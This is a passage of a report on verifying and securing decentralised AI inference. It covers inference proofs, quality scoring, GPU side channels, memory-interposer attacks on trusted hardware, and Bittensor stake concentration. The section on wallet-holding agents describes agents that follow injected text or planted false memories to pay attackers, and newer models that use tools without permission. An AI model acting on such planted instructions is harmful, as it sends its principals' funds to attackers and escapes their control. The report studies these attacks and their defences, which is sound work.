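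Solberg's system proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. Proving took 92.5 seconds for a sequence of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one of 16,384, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof for the shorter sequence costs about 6.4 cents and takes up 135 mebibytes, far too much for a blockchain to store routinely. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

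Anchuri and colleagues note that the older zkLLM system took around 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Solberg calculates that the new system is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token.

The proof covers only the integer version. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, that version chose the same next token as the ordinary model 86.3% of the time. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, was 8.3% higher. On two newer Qwen models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original models' scores. A miner who honestly ran the ordinary model couldn't produce a valid proof, so the whole network would have to switch to the integer version. Customers would be accepting a quantised model in exchange for certainty about which model they get.

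Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak secret weights, so the system suits open models. FlashProve, a separate system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that FlashProve can prove inference by Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens.

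### Paying for good answers instead

Proof of Quality does not test which model ran. Evaluators, usually other models or automatic measures of text quality, score each answer, and the network pays the miner according to the combined score. A small model therefore earns as much as a large one if both correctly tell a tenant how much notice a landlord must give.

That may suit a customer who only wants good answers, but not the charity if it has tested its own model for harmful advice, because it has never tested the substitute. The evaluators can also miss an invented legal rule in plausible text.

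*A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several quality signals with reference scores for 2,000 answers and summaries. The table gives each signal's Pearson correlation with the reference scores. A correlation of 1 means the signal rises exactly in line with the reference, 0 means there is no linear relationship, and −1 means the signal falls exactly as the reference rises.

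| Signal | Overall | Answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to a reference text | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Match between request and output | −0.44 | −0.57 | 0.10 |
| Agreement among evaluators | −0.38 | −0.55 | 0.19 |
| Default combination of all signals | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Combination without the two negative signals | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The second signal was supposed to reward answers that address the question, but it tended to favour worse ones. A network that relied on it would have paid miners to give worse answers. The default combination also did worse than the best single evaluator, which reached 0.754. Removing the two negative signals raised the combination to 0.760, slightly above that evaluator. Tian and colleagues appear to have chosen which signals to remove using the same 2,000 texts, so the advantage might disappear on new ones.

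The most reliable signal comes from comparing an answer with a reference text, but there may be no reference when a tenant asks a new question. The general reputation of the model that produced the answer also counts for 15% of the default score. Unless the network confirms which model that was, a miner could raise its score by falsely claiming to run a famous one.

Evaluators can also be dishonest. Tian and colleagues report that using median scores and weighting evaluators by past reliability limited attacks most in their simulations. But if most evaluators prefer long, confident answers, the median will reflect that preference, and miners will learn to write that way. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that robust ways of combining scores can't fully correct a quality signal that measures the wrong thing.

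### How large a penalty has to be

Networks can save money by checking only some answers and punishing the cheats they find. Suppose a miner saves g on each request by running a cheaper model, the network checks a random fraction q of requests, and a check catches this kind of cheating with probability d. Leaving aside the future rewards in the general slashing condition, a penalty P makes cheating unprofitable if

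P > g / (qd)

If the miner saves 0.6 cents per request by cheating, the network checks 1% of requests and each check has a 95% chance of catching cheating, the penalty must exceed 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.95) = 63 cents to deter it. The miner would cheat about 105 times on average before being caught, saving 63 cents in total. If dishonest committees approved 16% of the bad answers that honest ones would have caught, the penalty would have to exceed about 75 cents.

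If a check wrongly flags an honest miner with probability f, the miner loses an average of qfP per request. At the minimum penalty, this equals fg/d, or about 0.006 cents when f is 1%. This average doesn't depend on how many requests the network checks, but checking fewer replaces many small wrongful penalties with a few large ones.

The formula is reliable only if the estimate of d is accurate for the cheat the miner actually chooses. If a miner makes the model look back at only 16 tokens and the network checks only layer boundaries, d is close to zero and no realistic penalty is large enough. The miner must also not know in advance which requests the network will check.

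Having verifiers repeat every answer can add less time than proving a small share of answers. Wang and colleagues' timings imply that five verifiers who each repeat every answer would add about 13% to the inference time, while Solberg's imply that a full proof of 1% of answers would add 41–50%. However, repeating the answers requires the network to trust its verifiers.

| Method | Cost | What a pass means | What it depends on |
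|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the answer in one pass | About 2.6% of inference time per verifier | The internal values are close to those of the promised model | Access to the weights, mostly honest verifiers and a suitable margin |
| Optimistic verification | Little checking unless someone objects, but fixed-order arithmetic slows inference by 58–98% | Nobody successfully disputed the answer | At least one honest party who repeats the work |
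| Proving random operations | About 100 times the inference time for a very small model | Less than half of the computation was outside the permitted error, at the default setting | Cryptography, and tests of which cheats exceed the threshold |
| Following random paths | Milliseconds to prepare the evidence | The model probably wasn't one that behaves very differently | Experiments on a few models and attacks |
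| Proving every step | 41–50 times the inference time for a 32-billion-parameter model | The integer version of the promised model produced the answer | Cryptography, and a network that serves the integer version |
| Proof of Quality | Running the evaluators on each answer | The evaluators rated the text highly | Honest evaluators and a valid measure of quality |

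## Laboratory attacks on shared and attested hardware

A miner who runs the promised model correctly can still read customers' questions. On rented hardware, one customer's job may spy on another job on the same graphics processor (GPU), and the machine's owner may spy on any job or alter it. Cloud companies mainly have to protect customers from one another, because the company owns the machines and has contracts and a reputation to lose. Open networks also have to protect customers from the owner, who is anonymous and can physically open the machine.

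### Spying on a neighbour's job

GPUs have small areas of fast working memory, and some chips don't clear them when one program stops and another starts. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) wrote a program that read the leftover data. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, it collected about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a piece of another program, or about 181 megabytes for one query to a 7-billion-parameter language model. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer. They also found the flaw in some chips from Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not in Nvidia's.

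A program can also leak information through its timing. In a cache attack, the attacker's program fills a shared area of fast memory with its own data, waits, and then times reading it back. A slow read means that another program has pushed that data out. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, used this effect to send about 4 megabytes per second between two cooperating programs on different GPUs in one Nvidia server. A program that isn't cooperating leaks less, but the researchers could still identify which application was running. Renting a whole GPU may therefore not prevent leaks if a stranger rents another GPU in the same server.

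Other attacks damage the neighbour's job. Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can disturb the electrical charge in nearby rows and flip a bit. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar did this on an Nvidia RTX A6000 and produced eight flips. In their tests, a single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. A flip can do this much damage because it can make a weight far larger. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 16-bit number, flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into 32,768.

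Error-correcting memory repairs single-bit flips, but it slowed inference by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. A miner who sells speed and capacity has a reason to leave it off, so induced faults, like leaks between jobs, are an amplified threat.

### How a chip vouches for its code

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect a job from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the job's memory and can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the code it is running. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to GPUs.

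Suppose the housing charity wants a miner's machine to analyse tenants' letters without letting the miner read them. The charity checks the program and records its hash, known as a measurement. When the miner loads the program, the processor measures it again. The program then creates a public and a private key, and the processor signs a report containing the measurement and the public key. The charity checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the machine's security software is up to date, and that the measurement matches the one it recorded. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the letters with the public key. If the hardware works as promised, only the approved program can decrypt them.

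A network can release rewards in the same way. *FLAI Protocol* (Yune and Balan, 2026) describes a system in which a TEE scores participants' updates to a shared model, and a smart contract checks the signature and measurement before it pays anyone. In a prototype with ten SGX servers and up to 500 simulated participants, protected scoring added 11–18 milliseconds per participant. This small overhead makes TEEs attractive compared with cryptographic proofs, which can take many times as long as the work itself.

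The attestation report covers the code but not the quality of its inputs, so a TEE can run the training code correctly on doctored tenancy documents. The report also doesn't show where the hardware is. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a developer of blockchain software that uses TEEs, points out that an attestation looks the same whether it comes from a large data centre or a garage.

### Listening to encrypted memory

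In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks that require physical access to a server. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

They exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. If K is the processor's secret key, a is a memory address and P is the data, the encrypted value is

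C = E(K, a, P)

The same data at the same address always produces the same C. If the charity's program stores either "eviction" or "repairs" at one address, an eavesdropper who has learned which encrypted value matches which word can tell from then on which word is stored there, without knowing K.

TEE.fail uses such repetitions to steal a signing key, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain. Each signature depends on a fresh secret number k. The signing program handles k a few bits at a time and looks up a stored table entry for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. The attackers recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the program filled the table, then matched the later lookups to those entries. Anyone who knows k can work out the private key d from the signature's two public parts,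 r and s, and the hash h of the signed message:

d = (sk − h) / r (mod n)

Here n is a fixed public number. The researchers needed to observe only one signing operation.

Their equipment could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also emptied the processor's cache to force the data out to memory. An outside hacker would have to break into the operating system first, but the machine's owner already controls it.

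| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to read and change memory that SGX protects |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that can certify forged SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

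Battering RAM actively tampers with memory addressing. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell, so the attacker can reach protected data through the second address. The price given for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the university of some of its developers.

The prices exclude the server, but they are far below the roughly $170,000 that earlier work gave for such equipment. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand and used tweezers and simple soldering irons. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at Ritual, says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted by Schneier in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls it a three-minute attack. The difference could matter to an intruder in a data centre, but it hardly matters to a miner who has the hardware at home.

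### What forged reports unlocked

The WireTap researchers demonstrated their attack against four blockchain networks: Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE. They joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret seed from which the network derives its encryption keys. According to SecurityWeek, the keys they extracted in their attacks on Secret and Phala let them decrypt smart contract data across each network.

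TEE.fail went further and forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers also broke the protections of a laboratory copy of BuilderNet, a system for assembling Ethereum blocks. A dishonest BuilderNet operator could have front-run users' transactions without anyone noticing. On Secret, the researchers also obtained the master key by reading a private key directly from a node's protected memory. That attack needed no forged report, so a better attestation system alone wouldn't have prevented it.

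The most important result for AI concerns dstack, Phala's software for running programs in TDX. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while running a language model's front end without TEE protection. If a miner did this to the charity, the charity would see valid reports for both the processor and the GPU and send its tenants' letters to an unprotected machine. The miner could also swap the model.

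An attacker with a stolen key can sign reports on any computer, and so could try to register many machines that don't exist. Intel's reports include an identifier for each processor, which a network could use to allow only one account per processor. The attacker would then need another processor for each fake machine, but could still use the one account to lie about what code is running.

Blockchain contracts can inherit the weakness from shared software. Automata supplies a contract that checks Intel attestations and runs on 11 blockchains, according to the Ritual engineer's review. TEE.fail's forged report passed this contract's check on a test network. A project that relies on that check alone would admit a forger's machine, though several of Automata's users apply further checks.

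### Replies from chip makers and networks

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption offers only limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access, and does not protect against changes to the data or replays of old data. It said it had stated these limits in 2021, and it did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An integrity mode on newer processors can help against Battering RAM's method, but does not stop an interposer from recognising repeated values. Intel kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the later attack of that name. AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope, and announced no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

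A software update can't fix existing Intel chips, because the encryption is built into the hardware. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). It also supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, too little for a 14-gigabyte language model, while SGX on servers supports up to a terabyte.

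The networks replied that their users were safe. Flashbots, which works on BuilderNet, said the live system admits only operators in vetted clouds and checks their IP addresses. Secret Labs said neither data nor funds were at risk, and that it runs its AI servers itself with certified cloud providers. Phala shut down its SGX machines and said a closed group of participants held its master key.

These are the companies' own assurances, but they don't contradict the laboratory results. The companies say they don't admit dishonest owners, while the researchers showed what such an owner could do if admitted. According to the Ritual engineer's review, every network that published a response already restricted membership or began to afterwards. Their security therefore depends on giving up some of the openness that distinguishes them from a cloud company.

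Restricting membership also does not protect old records if somebody has already copied a master key. The ledger keeps those encrypted records permanently, so the thief could still decrypt them after the network changed the key.

### A guarded building and a garage

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which is reasonable for hardware in a well-run data centre. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric access control, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. To fit an interposer there, an attacker would have to get past these defences, work on a running server unnoticed and retrieve the results. Google would also lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from a customer's data.

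A miner at home faces none of these obstacles and can buy the equipment, practise for weeks and try again after every mistake. The threat model excludes attacks by whoever holds the machine, the very person the charity wants to stop from reading its letters. In an open network that pays for attested work, any new participant could be such an attacker.

Guards don't remove every risk. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A government can also order a cloud company to hand over data, sometimes in secret. The company controls the network connections and much of the software around a TEE, so it may be able to capture information there without touching the memory.

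Other designs try to make home machines trustworthy. Darkbloom, a project from Eigen Labs, runs AI inference on people's Apple computers and relies on Apple's security features to identify the machines. According to the Ritual engineer's review, the operating system isolates the job but the hardware does not encrypt its memory, and the protection is comparable to that of a hardened software container. Eigen Labs also runs the central coordinator.

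### Checks that still help

Location checks address the gap most directly. Flashbots has designed a protocol that combines evidence from the chip maker and the data centre's operator. Intel has announced Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement, which helps if someone has stolen the processor's keys. But Intel hadn't released the tools when the Ritual engineer reviewed the scheme.

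Phala, Secret Labs and others launched a different scheme, Proof of Cloud, in which people verify where particular machines are. The reviewer found that only this human check was working, and smart contracts could not yet consult the results. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a network could also keep a list of individual processors in known safe places. All these methods still require trust in a data centre or a witness, though no longer in a stranger.

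Microsoft's Azure signs evidence that a virtual machine is running on its cloud, and Secret lets machines with this evidence join its network without a vote. Google's standard TDX virtual machines had no such signature at the time of the review. Google publishes their startup software, so someone could run it outside Google and produce an attestation report indistinguishable from one made in a Google data centre.

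Redundancy protects correct results but endangers secrets. Suppose each of N operators is dishonest with probability p, independently of the others. If all of them repeat the same job and one honest operator can expose a wrong answer, the chance of an undetected false result is at most

p^N

But if every operator sees the tenants' letters, the chance that at least one can leak them is

1 − (1 − p)^N

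With five operators and a p of 5%, the chance of a false result is about three in ten million, while the chance of exposure is 23%. Secure multi-party computation can reduce the risk of a leak by splitting the secret so that no operator has all of it, but it slows the work. Neither calculation applies if one owner runs all five machines under different names.

Using chips from several makers helps against a flaw in one product, such as the one in EPYC Milan. It helps much less against a machine's owner who has an interposer, since TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD machines. As with redundancy, adding another maker's chips helps when all the machines must agree on a result, but not when each machine receives a copy of the secret.

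Networks can also replace keys often and require fresh attestations. Fresh attestations reveal machines with outdated software, but someone who has stolen an attestation key can sign a new report whenever the network requires one. Replacing the keys that encrypt the data is more useful, because a stolen key then decrypts only the data from a short period. However, the network must also stop giving new keys to the compromised machine, which it can do only after discovering the theft.

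## Tests of prompt injection against agents that hold wallets

Secure hardware doesn't protect an agent from the text it reads. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay an attacker and the model follows it, a trusted execution environment will still run that model correctly. This kind of prompt injection carries over from centralised AI, as does jailbreaking, in which the attacker is the user and words a request so that the model breaks its own rules.

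If the housing charity gives an agent a wallet to pay contractors for repairs, a successful prompt injection can cost the charity money. A company's agent with a payment card runs a similar risk, but the card issuer can often reverse a fraudulent charge. No operator can reverse a confirmed blockchain transfer. On many chains, an attacker can also see the agent's pending payment and react before it goes through. Attackers deceive the model the same way they do in centralised AI, but the wallet increases the damage.

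### From input to signature

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) surveys 317 works and presents a threat model that covers a transaction from the agent's first input to its execution.

The agent first reads web pages, invoices, price feeds and blockchain data, and attackers can write to many of these sources. Even a token's name can contain an instruction, since whoever creates the token chooses its name. A false price can cause a loss without any instruction. An agent that reasons correctly will still overpay for a token if a feed lists it at ten times its real price.

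The agent then plans, using its memory and the results its tools return. The charity's rules and a stranger's text often end up in the same context, where the model may be unable to tell which has authority. An attacker who controls a tool can feed the agent false results. Algithami lists memory among the things to protect, but does not put attacks on memory in a class of their own.

Next, a person or program approves the transaction. Compromised wallet software can show the approver one payment and submit another for signature. To prevent this, the signing device can check that the bytes it signs match the ones in the preview. An attacker can also make the agent send harmless requests until the approvers stop reading them closely, then change the destination address.

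Signing a transaction requires a private key, and a thief who has the key doesn't need to deceive anyone. Once signed, the transaction may be publicly visible while it waits to be processed. If the agent is buying tokens, an attacker can buy first to push up the price, then sell right after the agent's purchase. This is called a sandwich attack and, like other kinds of front-running, is a new threat.

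### A false memory in ElizaOS

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation tested ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can post on social media and trade. They gave an agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet. When a reply to one of its posts asked for money, the agent sent 0.001 ether, first on a test network and then on the real one. ElizaOS keeps private keys where the model can't read them, but this didn't prevent the transfers because the model could still call the software that used the key.

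Marking outside posts as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in them stopped this attack. However, defences of this kind failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS kept conversations from all its users and platforms in one database, so the genuine transfer was in the model's history, and the model treated the attacker's request as another legitimate one.

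The researchers then planted a false history through a message on Discord, a chat service. The agent replied only to the harmless question at the end, but it stored the whole message. When another user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. In a separate test, they wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's database, which also redirected a transfer. That route is harder because the attacker first has to break into the database.

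It is unclear how many working agents were exposed. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) points out that ElizaOS agents can trade only if their developers add optional plugins, and that outsiders can't see which plugins an agent has.

### How often false memories work

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks such as transfers, trades and votes. The main test had 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks. The researchers compared attacks that hid malicious text in the results of the agent's tools with attacks that put it in a false record of the agent's past actions. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as buying a different token.

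Each model worked under three sets of instructions: a standard set, one that warned about suspicious content, and one that required the user to confirm every transaction. The table combines the results for all types of task.

| Model | Injected text succeeded, standard instructions | False memory succeeded, standard | False memory succeeded, with warning | False memory succeeded, with confirmation | Normal tasks completed, standard | Normal tasks completed, with confirmation |
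|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 93% | 92% | 62% | 90% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 95% | 77% | 48% | 90% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 78% | 64% | 46% | 76% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 75% | 51% | 40% | 93% | 75% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted almost all injected text but acted on false memories in three quarters of cases. Part of this gap may come from where the text appeared. In a published transcript, the false memory is in a message labelled as the user's, and developers often train models to trust users more than tool results. However, the injected text had the advantage of naming the user and the model, while the false memories had only a neutral introduction.

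The confirmation rule is less effective than it appears, because some attacks failed only because the agent did nothing. GPT-4o completed 122 of the 135 normal tasks under the standard instructions but only 25 when it had to ask for confirmation, probably because nobody was there to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed most of its normal tasks under this rule, and 40% of the false memories still worked.

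Patlan and colleagues had more success when they trained Qwen2.5-14B further on examples that included false memories. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed slightly more normal tasks. But the test used 121 attacks and 31 simple tasks that each needed only one action. An attacker who knew about the training might also word the false memories differently.

### Tests on newer models

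None of the four models in CrAIBench is current, and there appears to be no published rerun on models from 2026. The closest test on recent models is in *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026), which ran Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model as wallet agents on ten tasks each, six of which contained an injection. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake trading pool, but both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a service that claims to move tokens to another blockchain. None of the injections used false memories, and the agents knew they were in a test environment, which may have made them more careful.

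Other researchers have tested false memories in newer models outside finance. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports ten trials for each combination of model and goal. Planted memories never made GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus leak login details, though they sometimes made weaker models do so. But they often made both of the stronger models use tools without permission. GPT-5.5 also promoted the attacker's chosen brand in all ten trials, compared with 40% for the older GPT-5.2. A false payment address is probably more like a planted preference than a request for a password, so the password results give the charity little reassurance.

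CrAIBench assumed that the false memory was already in place. The full chance of a loss from one attempt is

P(loss) = P(stored) × P(retrieved and followed)

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured the first factor, using false memories meant to change a model's behaviour. With a simple warning in the instructions, GPT-5.5 stored 94.6% of the false memories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 21% and Gemini 3.1 stored none. With an optimised warning, all six models tested stored 6.2% or less. The wording of a warning can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

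A defence can also act after the model has stored the memory. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), models saved the false fact in all 2,520 attack runs, and no defence prevented this, but a memory sandbox reduced the attack's success to 11.1%. Patlan and colleagues recommend isolating memories and checking their integrity in shared agents like the one on Discord and X. If the charity's agent kept a separate memory for each user, a stranger's message couldn't change where a tenant's payment went. But the agent also couldn't use information from one user to help another.

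Low success rates don't limit the loss if attackers can keep trying. Suppose the agent stores 5% of false memories and acts on 75% of those. One attempt then has a 3.75% chance of success, but with 20 independent attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0375)²⁰ ≈ 53%

If the agent can spend the whole balance, one success is enough to empty the wallet.

### Limits that the model cannot change

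A wallet can be a smart contract with spending rules. The agent proposes a payment, and the contract checks the amount and the address before any money moves. It doesn't read the invoice or the agent's reasons, so persuasive text has no effect on it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing spending caps, lists of approved recipients and time limits as close to the wallet as possible.

If the wallet releases at most B in any 24 hours and the charity takes d days to notice a theft, then

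loss ≤ B × d

With a daily limit of $500 and a three-day delay, the charity loses at most $1,500, even if the wallet contains $50,000 and the attacker deceives the model every time. This holds only if the contract has no bugs and the agent can't raise the limit or use the key in any other way. Algithami suggests that a person approve any increase in the limit through a separate channel, such as a hardware wallet, so that an attacker who controls the agent's conversation can't approve it.

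Combining payment rules can weaken them. *AESP* (2026), a design for agent payments, approves a payment if it satisfies any one of the agent's policies. If the charity has an everyday policy with a $100 limit and an emergency policy with a $1,000 limit, a deceived agent can spend up to $1,000 under the emergency policy unless that policy has other conditions. *AESP* requires a person to authorise changes that give an agent more permissions, so that person needs to check each new policy against the existing ones.

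An allow-list, which restricts payments to approved addresses, can block transfers to strangers, but it doesn't stop the agent from overpaying an approved plumber or paying for work that was never done. It also prevents the agent from hiring a new plumber when a boiler bursts on a Sunday. A member of staff could authorise that payment with a second signature, but only if someone is available. Patlan and colleagues regard manual confirmation as a last resort because it removes much of the benefit of automation. A second AI model could sign faster, but an attacker may deceive both models if they read the same false invoice.

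### Checking what a transaction will do

Many wallets simulate a transaction before signing and show the expected result. Ghosh points out that the blockchain can change between simulation and execution. For example, the owner of an upgradeable trading contract can replace its code after the simulation, so that a trade that looked safe empties the wallet.

Ghosh's alternative adds conditions to the transaction itself. Suppose a simulation predicts that the charity will receive 4 ether in a trade. With a 1% tolerance, the wallet requires at least 3.96 ether and cancels the whole transaction if less arrives. The wallet also checks other balances, amounts received by payees, spending permissions and ownership of contracts. Before the transaction is signed, a program proves that any result that meets these conditions satisfies the owner's policy, assuming prices stay within 0.5% of their stated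 values.

Ghosh compared the defences on 140 harmful and 120 honest scenarios in a simulated market.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios completed | Total gain to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allow-list | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| The same, with conditions in the transaction | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

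Simulation alone missed all 50 attacks in which something changed after the check. With the added conditions, the wallet cancelled the transaction in 40 of these attacks, and in the other ten the attacker found no profitable move. Ghosh designed both the defence and the scenarios, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against real attackers. A stronger reason to trust it is that the wallet checks the actual result in the same step as the payment.

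Ghosh also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review transactions in 120 of the scenarios. The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks, both with and without a simulation. The simulation helped it detect fake trading pools but made it worse at detecting the contract whose code changed later, an attack it approved in all five cases with the simulation and in two of five without. It did detect some risks that the wallet's rules can't express, such as a large trade with no minimum price.

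The attacks that got through Ghosh's full defence were slow drains. The policy allowed each transaction to lose up to

3% of the value sent + $25

to cover normal trading costs. An attacker's pool that took about 1.8% per trade stayed under this limit. Only a total budget of $5,000 per session stopped the drain, after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760. An attacker who returned in the next session could start again. The defence also doesn't cover permissions that an agent signs outside the blockchain, which a thief might use later.

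The extra checks added about $1 per transaction at a moderate fee level and restricted what the agent could do. The policy treats a real bridge like a fake one, because both take tokens and return nothing immediately, so the owner has to approve real bridges in advance. The wallet completed 183 of 200 ordinary transactions, run in five test sessions of 40 each. The session budget blocked nine legitimate transactions in three of the sessions, because normal fees count towards the same total as stolen funds. A larger budget would have let them through, but it would also have let an attacker steal more by draining the wallet slowly.

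## What on-chain records show about concentration in Bittensor

Simulations suggest that colluding validators can capture a subnet's payments with 40–50% of the stake. Bittensor's public ledger gives some evidence of how many wallets it would take to reach that share. Lui and Sun collected 6.66 million daily records from the ledger, covering 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Each record gives a wallet's stake, reward and "performance" score in one subnet.

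### Two measures of inequality

The Gini coefficient compares every pair of holders. If n wallets hold amounts xᵢ, with an average of x̄, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

If one wallet holds 75 tokens and another holds 25, the difference of 50 counts once in each direction, so G = 100 / (2 × 4 × 50) = 0.25. G is 0 when all wallets hold the same amount and close to 1 when one wallet out of many holds everything.

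The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of the holders' shares:

HHI = Σᵢ sᵢ²

For the same two wallets, the HHI is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same value, in this case 1.6.

Lui and Sun's best-known result is that the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake in the median subnet. That figure combines validators with miners, who need little stake. Only validators' stake affects the scoring, so the figures for validators alone are more useful.

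| Median across subnets | All wallets | Validators only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stake held by the top 1% | 90% | 66% |
| Gini coefficient of stake | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| HHI of stake | 0.089 | 0.060 |
| Share of rewards earned by the top 1% | 24% | 69% |

Excluding miners lowers the top 1%'s share of stake by 24 percentage points but hardly changes the Gini coefficient. The study's "overall" Gini coefficients seem to combine separate results for miners and validators without pooling the wallets. For example, the mean overall coefficient for rewards is 0.756, exactly halfway between 0.533 for miners and 0.979 for validators.

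The Gini coefficient and the HHI also indicate different levels of concentration. A Gini coefficient of 0.98 is close to the maximum, but an HHI below 0.15 means an unconcentrated market under the US competition thresholds that Lui and Sun cite. The measures differ because empty wallets raise the Gini coefficient but don't affect the HHI. If ten wallets hold 10 tokens each, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the HHI is 0.1. Adding 90 empty wallets raises the Gini coefficient to 0.9 and leaves the HHI at 0.1.

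*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) found a similar problem with two other tokens, Chainlink and Uniswap. Whether ownership looked decentralised depended on the measure used, and the paper recommends reporting a range instead of a single number. The competition thresholds are also a poor guide to security, because a market with 17 equal firms is competitive, but nine of 17 equal validators could decide who gets paid on Bittensor.

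### How many wallets make a majority

The number of wallets needed to hold more than half of the stake measures the danger more directly. Lui and Sun found that in over half of the subnets, less than 1% of the wallets could form a 51% majority.

This percentage is hard to convert into a number of attackers. Lui and Sun count 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in some subnets, but *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) reports that a subnet has room for at most 256 participants at a time. If a similar limit applied during the period Lui and Sun studied, most of those wallets must have participated at different times. In a subnet with 15,000 wallets, one per cent is 150 wallets, many of which may no longer have been active.

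Lui and Sun's test of possible remedies gives a better estimate because it uses daily, weekly and monthly snapshots. In those snapshots, 1–2% of wallets were typically enough for a majority, or about three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256.

The HHI provides a rough check on this estimate. However unequal the holdings are, k wallets can hold at most

√(k × HHI)

of the stake. At the median validator HHI of 0.060, four wallets can hold no more than 49%, so a majority takes at least five. Half of the subnets had a higher HHI, and fewer wallets might be enough there.

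Five wallets may also belong to fewer than five people. Validators can pass their stake's influence to other accounts, known as child keys, and TAO Daily's *Bittensor Rolls Out Major Mainnet Upgrade* describes this as the dominant way validators operate. But a large validator may hold stake from many delegators, who can move it if they object to its behaviour. Control over the scoring is then more concentrated than ownership of the tokens.

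None of these figures is evidence that an attack took place. The five largest validators in a subnet may be honest competitors, and Lui and Sun did not check whether large holders submitted suspiciously similar scores or favoured the same miners.

### Stake, rewards and the "performance" score

Lui and Sun also calculated how closely stake, reward and performance moved together in each subnet.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
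|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Performance score and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |
| Stake and performance score | 0.45–0.65 | About 0 |

They conclude that Bittensor pays for wealth more than for quality, but the performance score doesn't measure quality. A miner's score reflects how much validators agree about the miner's work. A validator's score is its validator trust, which a weight copier can maximise without testing anything. The weak link between score and reward therefore shows only that agreement has a limited effect on pay.

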